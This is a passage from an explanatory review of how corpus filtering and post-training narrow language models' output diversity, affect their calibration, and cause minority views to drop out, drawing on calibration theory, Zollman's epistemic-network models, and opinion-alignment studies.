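| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

One version kept 34% of the base model's diversity and another kept 93%. Both used the same pretraining corpus and decoding settings, so neither filtering nor decoding can explain the difference.

Some of the lost diversity was mistakes. Think solved 93% of a set of school mathematics problems, while the RL-Zero versions solved 50% to 61%. To separate the loss of mistakes from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among correct answers alone. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was real narrowing, but on one programming test less than 10% remained. Wording stayed as varied or became more so, even as meaning became less varied, which fits the pattern of shared content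 in different words.

Narrowing can also make a common error harder to avoid. On TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, choosing the most frequent of 16 answers gave worse results than using a single answer made of the model's most probable words, because the models repeatedly gave the misconception.

Post-training also makes different models more alike. Qiu and colleagues compared Olmo 3 with Tülu 3, a separate model family, at matching stages. The embedding distance between the two fell from 0.252 after training on example answers to 0.172 after preference training and 0.164 after reinforcement learning, a total drop of about 35%.

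Researchers disagree about which training stage reduces diversity most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises earlier work that attributes the loss to preference training and found that training on example answers preserves diversity. The Think model lost most of its diversity when it was trained on example answers, but those answers came from only two AI models. The Instruct model's example answers came from more sources, and it lost less diversity at that stage. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise concludes that training on examples can raise or lower diversity, depending on the model and the data.

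### What prompting can recover

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy, verbalized sampling, that needs no further training. A user asks for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of one joke. The researchers reason that the most typical response to this request is a varied list, so a preference for typical responses reduces diversity less. In creative writing, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as ordinary prompting did.

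They also tested verbalized sampling on the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model at successive stages of post-training. The base model's poems had a diversity score of 45.4%. After preference training, the score with ordinary prompting was 10.8%, about 24% of the base model's score. With verbalized sampling, it was about 67% of the base model's score.

The gain in variety may not come from asking for probabilities. Zhang and colleagues found that asking for them worked better than asking for a plain list, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers did about as well or better. Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied metaphors by asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, although the number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

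If a new prompt recovers a missing answer, filtering can't have removed everything the model needed to produce it, so its absence from ordinary responses must have another cause. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to name a US state, ordinary prompting kept returning a few, such as California and Texas, even though the other states were also in the training text. Verbalized sampling gave probabilities close to each state's frequency in a web corpus.

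If no prompt brings back a claim, a filter may have removed it, but the claim may also never have been in the crawl, or the model may have failed to learn it. The recovery figures also compare models with their base models, which developers usually train on filtered text, so recovering 67% of a base model's diversity doesn't show what that model would have known without the filter. More varied poems are also weak evidence that a model knows rare facts, because it can invent a new metaphor but can't reliably invent a true report of a drug's side effect.

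### The experiment that would isolate filtering

To measure the effect of filtering, researchers would train identical models on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same crawl, give both the same post-training, and compare the range of claims in their answers. They would also need to test the models before post-training, because post-training could hide or preserve the filter's effect. The table shows two invented outcomes, with the unfiltered base model's diversity set to 100.

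| Training text | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100 | 35 |
| Filtered, if the loss carries through | 80 | 28 |
| Filtered, if post-training narrows both models to the same level | 80 | 35 |

In the last case, filtering would not change ordinary answers, but it could still limit what a user recovers with a better prompt. Think and Instruct lost diversity at different stages but ended at similar levels. This hints at such a floor, though both came from the same base model.

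No one appears to have published this experiment. Mohri and colleagues came closest by training models on filtered and unfiltered text, but they compared loss and test scores and left out post-training. The range of claims that Wright and colleagues measured grew during the years in which researchers released FineWeb-Edu and the DCLM filter, so any narrowing from stricter filters was too weak to prevent the rise. This trend can't replace the experiment, because developers changed much else in those years and most don't disclose which filters they used.

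A good version of the experiment would also test whether the models can produce particular claims. Before training, the researchers could list accurate claims that appear only on pages the filter rejects, and equally rare claims from pages it keeps. They would then ask both models about each claim, first with open questions and then with prompts meant to draw out unusual answers. If the model trained on filtered text failed only on claims from rejected pages, and the other model produced those claims, filtering would be the cause. If both models left the claims out of ordinary answers but produced them in response to the second set of prompts, the cause would be post-training or decoding.

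## Does filtering make a model overconfident?

Filtering may also affect a model's confidence in the claims it still makes. In theory, a model trained on filtered text should understate any disagreement the filter removed, and it should be overconfident wherever the removed dissent was often right. Experiments support some of the steps in this reasoning, but no published study appears to have tested the prediction by comparing the calibration of models trained on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same text.

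### Three meanings of calibration

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) explains calibration with the example of a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. For language models, researchers use "calibration" for three different comparisons.

One kind of calibration is the match between a model's next-word probabilities and its training text. If the model gives a word a probability of 20% in many passages, that word should come next in about 20% of them.

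Another is between confidence and accuracy on questions. Researchers group a model's answers by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct, and average the gaps. With *n* answers in total and *n*ᵦ in group *b*, the expected calibration error is

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*n*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|.

Suppose a model answers 50 questions with 60% confidence and gets 30 right, then answers 50 more with 90% confidence and gets 35 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0 and 20 points, so the calibration error is their average, 0.10. A model that gets 60% of all questions right and always reports 60% confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence is of little use because it doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

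The last comparison is between the disagreement a model reports and real disagreement among people or experts. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) asked models to predict how groups of people had answered survey questions and other tests. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one no better than an equal split between the options scores 0. If people divide 70 to 30 and a model predicts 85 to 15, it is off by 15 points where an equal split would be off by 20, so it scores about 25.

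A model can be accurate and still misjudge how much annotators disagree. For example, a model that always predicts the majority's label with 100% confidence would predict no disagreement, yet *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) points out that such a model has zero calibration error if the majority's label counts as correct.

### How a filter shifts the target

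Pretraining minimises log loss, which is also used to train quality classifiers. This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training text, so if a share *s* of the relevant passages dissent, a perfectly trained model gives dissent a probability of *s*.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning from words to whole answers. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but only 60% accurate. It could reduce its loss by making every wording of its most likely answer less probable, and training should lead to such an easy improvement. The argument applies only to text like the training text, so it doesn't show that the model will be calibrated on text the filter removed.

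Suppose 30% of informed sources on a question dissent, and the filter's retention ratio for dissent is 0.4. The share of dissent in the filtered corpus is

0.4 × 0.3 / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.7) = 0.12 / 0.82, or about 15%.

A perfectly trained model reports 15%. It is calibrated to its corpus but reports half of the real disagreement.

Whether the model's confidence also stops matching its accuracy depends on how often the dissenters are right. The table shows the gap between the model's confidence in the majority answer and how often that answer is right, across many questions with the same 30% dissent. The model's confidence is assumed to equal the majority answer's share of the text.

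| Questions on which dissenters are right | Trained on unfiltered text (70% confident) | Trained on filtered text (85% confident) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 points too confident | 35 points too confident |
| 30% | Calibrated | 15 points too confident |
| 15% | 15 points underconfident | Calibrated |
| 5% | 25 points underconfident | 10 points underconfident |

The filter makes calibration worse if the dissenters are right on more than about 22% of the questions. Below that rate, the dissent is mostly noise, so the filter improves calibration.

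The model's preferred answer stays the same in all these cases because the majority view remains the majority. On more evenly divided questions, the filter can change the answer. Suppose 60% of informed sources have abandoned an old view and the filter treats them as dissenters. With a retention ratio of 0.4, their share falls to 37.5% and the model goes back to the old view. At that ratio, this happens whenever their original share is between 50% and about 71%.

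The unfiltered web isn't a fair sample of informed opinion either, since many of its authors know little about their subject. A filter that removed mostly uninformed pages could bring the corpus closer to expert opinion. The example therefore applies only where judges mark down informed dissent, and researchers have not directly tested whether they do.

### Do trained models reproduce the shares in their text?

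If a model is calibrated to its training text, its average uncertainty about the next word (its entropy) should equal its average loss at the end of training. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) tested this in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*. In several sizes of OLMo 2, an earlier family of models from the developers of Olmo 3, entropy and loss matched closely on the text each model had last trained on. After further training on example answers, they no longer matched on the original pretraining text.

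This supports the idea that a model becomes calibrated to its latest training text and can lose its calibration to other text. However, the study didn't test filters, and the models were sometimes calibrated to text they hadn't trained on. Before the further training, their uncertainty also matched their loss on the example answers.

Perplexity on unfiltered text rises after filtering, but this alone doesn't show overconfidence, because the model may be as uncertain as it should be. It is overconfident on that text only if its loss is higher than the entropy of its predictions.

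In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether models reproduce the shares of conflicting answers in their training text. He trained small models on mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When all the wrong solutions followed the same false rule, models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters gave the correct solution 49% to 51% of the probability, close to its 50% share of the text. When the errors were random, the correct solution got about 55% to 57%.

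If the same holds for web text, a model should give a consistent minority position a probability roughly equal to its share of the corpus, so a filter that halves that share should roughly halve the probability. Filtering out scattered errors matters less, because the model already discounts some of them. But one of Krestnikov's consistent rules did lose probability to the correct answer, and mathematics problems are much simpler than disputes about medicine or politics.

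Style may also matter. In *Formality is Favored* (2024), models trained on conflicting biographies gave higher probability to the claims in more formal text. If dissenters write informally, a model might give their view less probability than its share of the training text, even without a filter.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala connect calibration with hallucination, the production of plausible but false statements. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, which a model can't work out from other facts. If *M* is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, divided by the number of documents, then with high probability

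hallucination rate ≥ *M* − miscalibration − small terms.

Suppose 10% of the training documents contain a fact that appears nowhere else. By a standard statistical estimate, about 10% of new documents would then contain a fact the model has never seen. A calibrated model must therefore give about 10% of its probability to unseen statements. Because it can't distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, nearly all of that 10% goes to falsehoods.

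The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors and at most one fact per document, and that the model writes without a prompt. The proof gives no statistical reason for the model to hallucinate about facts that appear more than once in the training text.

Filtering could raise *M* by turning facts that appear twice into facts that appear once. This is an inference from the theorem, which doesn't deal with filters. For example, a set of 10,000 documents might contain 1,000 facts that appear once, 1,000 that appear twice and 700 that appear ten times. The table shows the expected result if a filter keeps documents at random.

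| Documents kept | Facts that appear once | *M* |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 5,000 | About 1,007 | 20% |
| 1,000 | About 551 | 55% |

A real filter doesn't remove documents at random, so *M* could also fall. Kalai and Vempala suggest that many once-seen facts are unremarkable details in documents such as public meeting notes. If a filter removed 90% of the documents with once-seen facts and nothing else, *M* would drop to about 1%. The model would hallucinate less, but it would also learn fewer facts.

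A conventionality bias would make a filter more likely to remove some people's facts than others'. Suppose a filter keeps 40% of conventional pages and 16% of unconventional ones. A fact stated on two conventional pages has a 48% chance of keeping only one copy and a 36% chance of disappearing. For a fact stated on two unconventional pages, the chances are 27% and 71%, so the filter's main effect on such facts is to remove them.

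#### Experiments on once-seen facts

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained models on invented biographies and confirmed that the models hallucinated less when fewer biographies appeared only once. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by about 40% in a small T5 model but worsened its calibration. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it.

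Developers who repeat their highest-scoring pages, as the Olmo 3 team did, may be making a similar trade-off. Their models could become more reliable on the repeated material and too confident in it. Nobody seems to have checked this at the scale of a pretraining corpus.

Once-seen facts can also help a model make correct proposals that weren't in its training data. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained two open models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences. They varied the share of training examples whose type appeared only once and kept the number of examples fixed. A higher share led to more of these correct new proposals, but in the chemical formula task it also led to more hallucinations when the test came from the same source as the training data.

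When the researchers trained on the materials data for three or five passes instead of one, calibration error rose with the share of once-seen examples, and the gain in discoveries disappeared. Strict filtering leaves less text, which encourages repeated passes, so it might also harm calibration in this way. However, the experiment covered fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, not pretraining.

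### Rare facts and dialects

Filtering makes some facts rarer, so the closest available evidence is how well models are calibrated on rare facts. *I-CALM* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini were both better calibrated on common facts than on rare ones. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a similar problem with Amazon products. The share of Mistral's recommendations that existed in the catalogue fell from 52.1% to 28.2% for users whose target product was among the least popular, but the model's average confidence hardly changed.

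Models can also be overconfident when they choose popular answers. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), models' confidence stayed between about 0.54 and 0.59 however popular their chosen answer was, while their accuracy fell from 45% for the least popular choices to 3% for the most popular. The 3% depends on how often the test makes a popular option wrong, but the models' confidence did not fall with their accuracy. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) reports that adjusting confidence with measures of popularity cut calibration error from 0.356 to 0.050.

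These results suggest that when filtering makes a fact rare, accuracy may fall more than confidence. However, the results concern obscure facts, which are not necessarily disputed.

There is very little evidence on dialect, and it is partly reassuring. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested 22 models on 266 items in Indian English. Jev, a specialised decision model, had a calibration error of 0.063 on these items, compared with a median of 0.157 on seven similar tasks, although the researchers had expected it to be less well calibrated on dialect than on other tasks. The other 21 models all had errors of at least 0.181 on the dialect items.

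*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that 18% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers in Mandarin were wrong, compared with 11% in English. None of these studies separates the effect of filtering from the effect of having less text to begin with.

### What post-training does to confidence

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families. They asked each question 50 times, grouped answers with the same meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many post-trained models were overconfident.

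The result for base models is evidence against a large general effect of filtering, because their developers almost certainly filtered the pretraining text. But the questions covered trivia and mathematics, where informed sources rarely disagree. A filter could damage calibration on disputed questions without affecting it on these.

The type of post-training affects calibration. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the base model and a version trained on example answers were better calibrated than a version also trained on preference pairs. Unlike preference training, training on examples uses log loss, which rewards calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that training Qwen3 models on examples after reinforcement learning reduced their average calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034.

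Tests can also encourage overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess can only help. The wording of the training text may also affect confidence. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) traced some of OLMo 2's stated confidence to examples that resembled the confidence statement but shared no words with the question. A filter that favoured assertive prose over hedged forum posts might therefore make a model sound more confident, though the study didn't test this.

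Models also understate how much people disagree. Hu and colleagues found that post-training improved predictions of people's answers where most people agreed, but worsened them where people were divided. The best of the 45 models they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 out of 100. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), simulated finance chiefs differed about 25% less in their optimism than real ones.

Post-training could also magnify a filter's effect. Zhang and colleagues' formula for preference training raises the probabilities of equally good answers to the power *γ*, so a retention ratio *r* changes the final odds by a factor of *r*^*γ*. With *γ* = 3, a view with a 30% share before post-training would end up at about 7%. If filtering had first reduced that share to 15%, it would end up at about 0.5%. The value of *γ* is uncertain, however. Developers can also train a model to report disagreement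 more accurately. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) trained models on varied human responses, and these models had the best calibration in 9 of 15 comparisons with the base models and the developers' own post-trained versions.

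## Why does it matter if minority views and values drop out?

If filtering and post-training make a view rare in a model's answers, the harm depends on the kind of view. On a factual question, the missing view may be correct, or it may help people work out what is correct. On a question of values, there may be no correct answer, and the objection is that a widely used system leaves some people's positions out.

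### Mill's case for hearing dissent

The best-known argument for protecting unpopular opinions comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, published in 1859. Mill gave four reasons not to silence an opinion:

- It may be true, and anyone who denies this assumes their own infallibility.
- Even if it is mistaken, it often contains part of the truth, and the prevailing opinion seldom contains all of it.
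- If nobody contests a true opinion, most people will hold it as a prejudice, with little grasp of the reasons for it.
- The true opinion may also lose its meaning and become something people merely recite.

Mill thought that silencing an opinion harms those who reject it even more than those who hold it. With a language model, that means the harm falls mainly on its users.

The first reason is weak in fields where dissent is almost always wrong, but the last two apply even if every dissenter is wrong. A model can hardly explain what is wrong with objections that were missing from its training text.

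Mill was writing about laws and social pressure, whereas a corpus filter doesn't stop anyone from publishing. His argument applies to filters only to the extent that people ask models instead of reading the pages themselves. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) argues that similar outputs, though not a problem in themselves, become one because models increasingly distribute knowledge, which lets a few companies influence which subjects the public considers important.

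A developer could reply that filtering doesn't assume infallibility, because it only requires judging that a page is probably wrong, and people act on such judgments all the time. But these judgments are easier to defend if someone can find out when they are mistaken, and outsiders can't do that when developers keep their filters secret.

Mill also noticed that rules about tone favour the majority. He argued that dissenters get a hearing only if they write with careful moderation, while defenders of the prevailing opinion can be abusive with few consequences. An AI judge that marks down angry writing could have the same effect.

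Mill conceded that free discussion often makes partisans more extreme, but he thought it benefits calmer bystanders. Many people who ask a chatbot about a dispute are probably bystanders of this kind.

### When researchers agree too soon

The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled one way a community can lose a true opinion without silencing anyone. His example is the cause of peptic ulcers. By the early 20th century, researchers had some evidence for a bacterial cause and some for excess stomach acid. In 1954 a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers abandoned the bacterial theory. The study had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later established that bacteria cause most ulcers, and won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

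Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, describe Zollman's 2007 model with an example about doctors and two drugs. With his original numbers, it works like this:

1. Every doctor knows that drug A works for 50% of patients. Drug B is new, and works for either 50.1% or 49.9%. In fact B is the better drug.
2. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that B is better, and prescribes B if that belief is above 50%.
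3. In each round, every doctor treats 1,000 patients and shares the results with the colleagues they are in contact with.
4. The doctors update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and choose again.

Doctors can't learn about drug B from the results of drug A. If they all switch to A when B is better, they stop collecting evidence about B and never discover their mistake.

Bayes' rule shows how easily this can happen. If B works for *s* of 1,000 patients, a doctor who sees the result updates the odds that B is better as follows:

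new odds = old odds × (0.501 / 0.499)^(2*s* − 1000).

On average B works for 501 patients, which raises the odds by only 0.8%. But luck typically moves the number of successes by about 16 in either direction, which changes the odds by roughly 13%. About one batch in ten has 480 successes or fewer. A batch with 480 multiplies the odds by 0.85, so a doctor who was 53% confident in B falls to 49% and goes back to A.

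If ten doctors all share their results with one another, all ten see that unlucky batch. On its own, the batch would make every doctor whose confidence in B was between 50% and 54% give up B. If each doctor instead talks to only two neighbours, three people see the batch. Others may keep prescribing B, and the three can return to it after seeing their results. Zollman found that groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better option.

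Stubbornness can have the same benefit. In a 2010 version of the model, Zollman gave the researchers much stronger initial beliefs. The fully connected group then did best, because its members didn't give up early and eventually saw all the evidence. But when researchers were both stubborn and poorly connected, they often failed to agree within 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough to test each option and then ends.

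In Zollman's model, less communication can help because different doctors see different evidence. This doesn't support corpus filtering, because a filter removes the same pages for everyone who uses the resulting language model, reducing the evidence without preserving that variety. If the filter also removes reports about the unpopular drug, users could miss that evidence even while some doctors are still collecting it. This is only an analogy, since Zollman's model includes no AI.

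#### How often the effect appears

Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings, running each combination at least 10,000 times. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials per round, the advantage of having fewer connections fell below 2 percentage points when B worked 51% of the time and disappeared when B worked 52.5% of the time. At 52.5%, a typical round of 1,000 trials multiplies the odds in B's favour by about 150, so chance results seldom mislead the researchers for long.

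Larger groups also gained little from limited communication. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group chose the better option in 99.12% of runs, compared with 100% for the group in which each researcher had two neighbours. But the less connected group took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

Limiting communication therefore helps only when researchers are few, data are scarce and the options are nearly equal. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues think other remedies are better, such as having researchers keep exploring both options or requiring more data before drawing a conclusion. These remedies prevent early agreement without withholding good data from anyone.

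Transient diversity was still needed in all the models they discuss, but their criticism narrows the range of cases in which losing a minority view is harmful. A filter that removes dissent probably does little damage to inquiry about a heavily studied drug, but it could do more harm to inquiry about a rare disease, where the only evidence may be a few small studies.

### Cheap knowledge from the middle

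In Zollman's model, people lose a good option because of bad luck. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, describes how they might lose rare knowledge because common knowledge is easier to get. Peterson uses "knowledge collapse" to mean a progressive narrowing of the information available to people, and of what they think is available and worth having.

The model represents knowledge as a bell-shaped distribution, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people decide whether to pay for a sample from the full distribution, pay less for one from an AI, or do nothing. The AI supplies only knowledge within 0.75 standard deviations of the centre, so it leaves out roughly the outer two-fifths of the distribution. The 100 most recent samples make up public knowledge.

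People earn more if their sample moves public knowledge closer to the truth. When few people study the tails, a sample from there becomes more valuable, so anyone who notices this has a reason to pay the higher price. Public knowledge therefore narrows only if people learn too slowly what rare knowledge is worth, or if the AI is too cheap.

Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth with the Hellinger distance *H*, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Cutting a share 1 − (1 − *H*²)² from the edges of a distribution and rescaling the rest produces a distribution at distance *H* from the original. The last column of the table uses this formula to show the size of each gap.

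| Price of the AI's knowledge | Distance from the truth | Equivalent cut from the edges |
|---|---|---|
| No discount | 0.09 | 1.6% |
| 20% discount | 0.22 | 9% |
| 50% discount | 0.40 | 29% |

Peterson's main result is that a 20% discount leaves public knowledge 2.3 times further from the truth. The paper gives 3.2 times for a 50% discount, but the distances it reports imply about 4.4 times.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. In the default version, a new generation arrives every ten rounds and treats existing public knowledge as all there is to know. Without this turnover, public knowledge loses some of its tails but doesn't keep getting narrower. If the AI covers everything within two standard deviations of the mean, the effect is minimal. Peterson's AI also never supplies rare knowledge, whatever anyone asks, while a better prompt can often get a real model to produce an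 answer it rarely gives.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, reach a bleaker conclusion by modeling how AI advice affects people's effort to learn. In their model, people who study a problem for their own purposes also add a little to shared general knowledge. Accurate personal advice from an AI gives them less reason to study. If their effort falls sharply enough and the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears, even though the advice stays good. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that the result depends on how strongly people's effort responds, which Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar don't measure. The objection is fair, but the mechanism would matter for dissent because new dissenting claims come from people who investigate for themselves, and a gentler filter can't preserve claims that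 were never written down.

### The case against keeping more fringe text

In Peterson's model, every sample from the tails is part of the true distribution, so a community always gains by recovering it. This means the model can't be used to weigh rare truths against rare errors. On the web, the tails also include errors such as miracle cures and invented statistics. If most of the dissent that a filter removes is wrong, keeping it could spread more error than truth.

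Lasting disagreement also has drawbacks. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that the mechanisms that preserve diversity can also stop scientists from agreeing quickly on a theory that works. In the simulations in *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023), people who discounted their neighbours' evidence took longer to reach the truth. Rosenstock and colleagues also mention a model in which more communication helped the community when some participants were biased and simply tried to win others over to their view.

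Zollman's doctors can recover from a mistake because they treat patients and count the results, at least while someone still prescribes the better drug. Without such a check, they would have only a range of opinions. A simulation by Collins and others, which *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) summarises, supports this point. It starts from Rogers' paradox, the finding that easy copying may leave a population no better off, because copied knowledge goes out of date when too few people learn for themselves. Adding an AI that learned from the population's average didn't resolve the paradox, but letting people override the AI and relearn after copying failed did.

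Fringe text is therefore most useful where a reader or a model can check it. A dissenting page that reports patient numbers gives a later researcher something to test, whereas a thousand pages repeating that doctors are lying do not. This weakens the case for keeping all dissent. It also weakens the case for removing text because it looks unusual, since the page with the patient numbers may look just as unusual as the others.

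### Three kinds of pluralism

Evidence often can't settle questions of value. More data can resolve some of the factual disputes about assisted dying, for example, but not whether a country should allow it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model could represent people who disagree about such questions.

An *Overton pluralistic* model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. If a user asked about assisted dying, the model would set out the main positions and the reasons for each.

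A *steerable* model faithfully adopts a perspective when asked. It could answer a question first as a Catholic theologian would, and then as a patients' rights campaigner would.

A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 60% of a country's adults favour assisted dying, 30% would allow it only for terminal illness and 10% oppose it, the model would give those answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time over many conversations.

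Whether a user sees the view held by the 10% depends on the definition. The Overton model would include it in every answer, if 10% counts as a significant part of the population. A user who asked the distributional model once would have a 10% chance of seeing it. A user of the steerable model would have to know the view exists to ask for it.

Each kind also has risks. An Overton model can present weak positions as equal to strong ones. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, but models do this poorly. A steerable model can stereotype a group. A distributional model repeats a harmful opinion as often as people hold it, and someone has to choose which population it copies.

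Losing training text could affect these abilities differently. A distributional model needs each view to make up roughly the right share of the text. An Overton model can explain a position that makes up only a small share, as long as the text includes good arguments for it. A steerable model probably needs the most detail, because it has to answer as a member of a particular group would, including on subjects the group's members may seldom discuss online.

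### Whose opinions do models reflect?

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, made the first large comparison of language models' answers with opinion polls. They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and compared the models' answers with those of the general public and 60 demographic groups.

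For each question with *N* ordered answers, their alignment score is

1 − *W* / (*N* − 1),

where *W* is the average number of steps along the answer scale that responses would have to move to make the two distributions match. Suppose that on a four-point scale 50% of people choose the first answer, 30% the second and 20% the third, while a model always chooses the first. Then *W* is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7, and the score is 1 − 0.7/3, or about 0.77. A model can therefore ignore half the population and still get a fairly high score.

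The table compares an OpenAI base model with a later one that also learned from human feedback.

| Group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (trained with feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The later model matched every group in the table less well, with the biggest losses among conservatives and people on low incomes. It often assigned more than 99% of the probability to one answer, such as approval of Joe Biden. It therefore represented even liberals badly, because liberals disagree with one another. All nine models matched people over 65, widowed people and Mormons poorly. Each of the 60 groups was closer to overall US opinion than any of the models.

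Santurkar and colleagues also told the models to answer as members of particular groups. Most models improved a little, but usually by a similar amount for every group, so the gaps between groups remained.

Sorensen and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions using a different measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance (0 is a perfect match). After post-training, the distance of Google's Gemma 7B from US opinion rose from 0.36 to 0.52, and from Japanese opinion from 0.33 to 0.51. GPT-3's distances rose by only 0.01 to 0.02 for the same two countries, but the researchers weren't sure that its post-trained version was made from the base version they compared it with.

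#### More recent evidence

Later studies have found similar gaps. *AlignSurvey* (2025) reports that general-purpose models couldn't reliably reproduce survey results, especially for underrepresented groups. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) tested models with the Wahl-O-Mat, a German tool that compares a person's views with party positions. The models leaned towards left-wing parties, and larger models leaned more strongly. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025), larger models also showed stronger and more consistent bias when classifying sentiment towards politicians.

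*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' political answers shifted with the language of the prompt. But *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes an earlier study in which translating questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring Claude's answers closer to those of speakers of those languages.

A left-leaning answer doesn't always mean that a view has dropped out. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* points out that training text also reflects expert consensus, which coincides with progressive positions on some issues. A model that follows the experts on a factual question may simply be accurate, but expertise gives it less reason to prefer one side on a question of values.

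#### Tracing opinions to the corpus

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared the political stances of training documents and models' answers on several policy issues. Left-leaning documents were more common in every dataset. The average correlation between documents and answers was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern. For Olmo 3, the correlation was 0.91 in the base model and rose to 0.96 after training on example answers. This suggests that models acquire much of their political stance during pretraining.

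The study also found that filtering had only a limited effect on political content. Corpora that used different filters had very similar patterns across issues, with an average correlation of 0.96. This is evidence that common quality filters don't reshape a corpus's politics.

However, a correlation can miss a loss that is proportional across issues. If right-leaning pages made up 40%, 30% and 20% of the text on three issues, and a filter halved each share, the correlation between the shares before and after filtering would be exactly 1. The large web corpora the paper names, including C4, DCLM and FineWeb, are all filtered, so a loss common to all of them wouldn't show up. A correlation between documents and answers also doesn't establish that the documents caused the answers. A stronger test would change only the political mix of the pretraining text and then compare the models.

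### Was the unfiltered web ever representative?

One objection to the concern about filtering is that the web was never a fair sample of humanity. People who write a lot online differ from those who don't, and some groups hardly appear at all. Even the base models that Sorensen and colleagues tested were 0.36 to 0.43 away from US opinion, farther than Japanese opinion was, at 0.26. Those models were probably trained on filtered text, so the web alone may not explain the gap, but unfiltered text seems unlikely to close it.

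An unfiltered corpus isn't necessarily neutral, but filtering can make its imbalance worse. Suppose a group makes up 10% of a population but writes 4% of its web text. A filter that kept the group's text at half the rate of other text would cut its share to about 2%, while one that kept it at 2.7 times the rate would raise its share to about 10%. Developers who want a representative corpus may therefore need to select in favour of groups the web underrepresents, rather than stop filtering.

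Inquirers need access to the best evidence for a theory, however few people accept it, so representativeness is mostly the wrong standard for inquiry. When Warren and Marshall revived the bacterial theory of ulcers, very few researchers believed it, and a corpus that matched doctors' opinions would have contained hardly any pages in its favour.

### Can post-training put missing views back?

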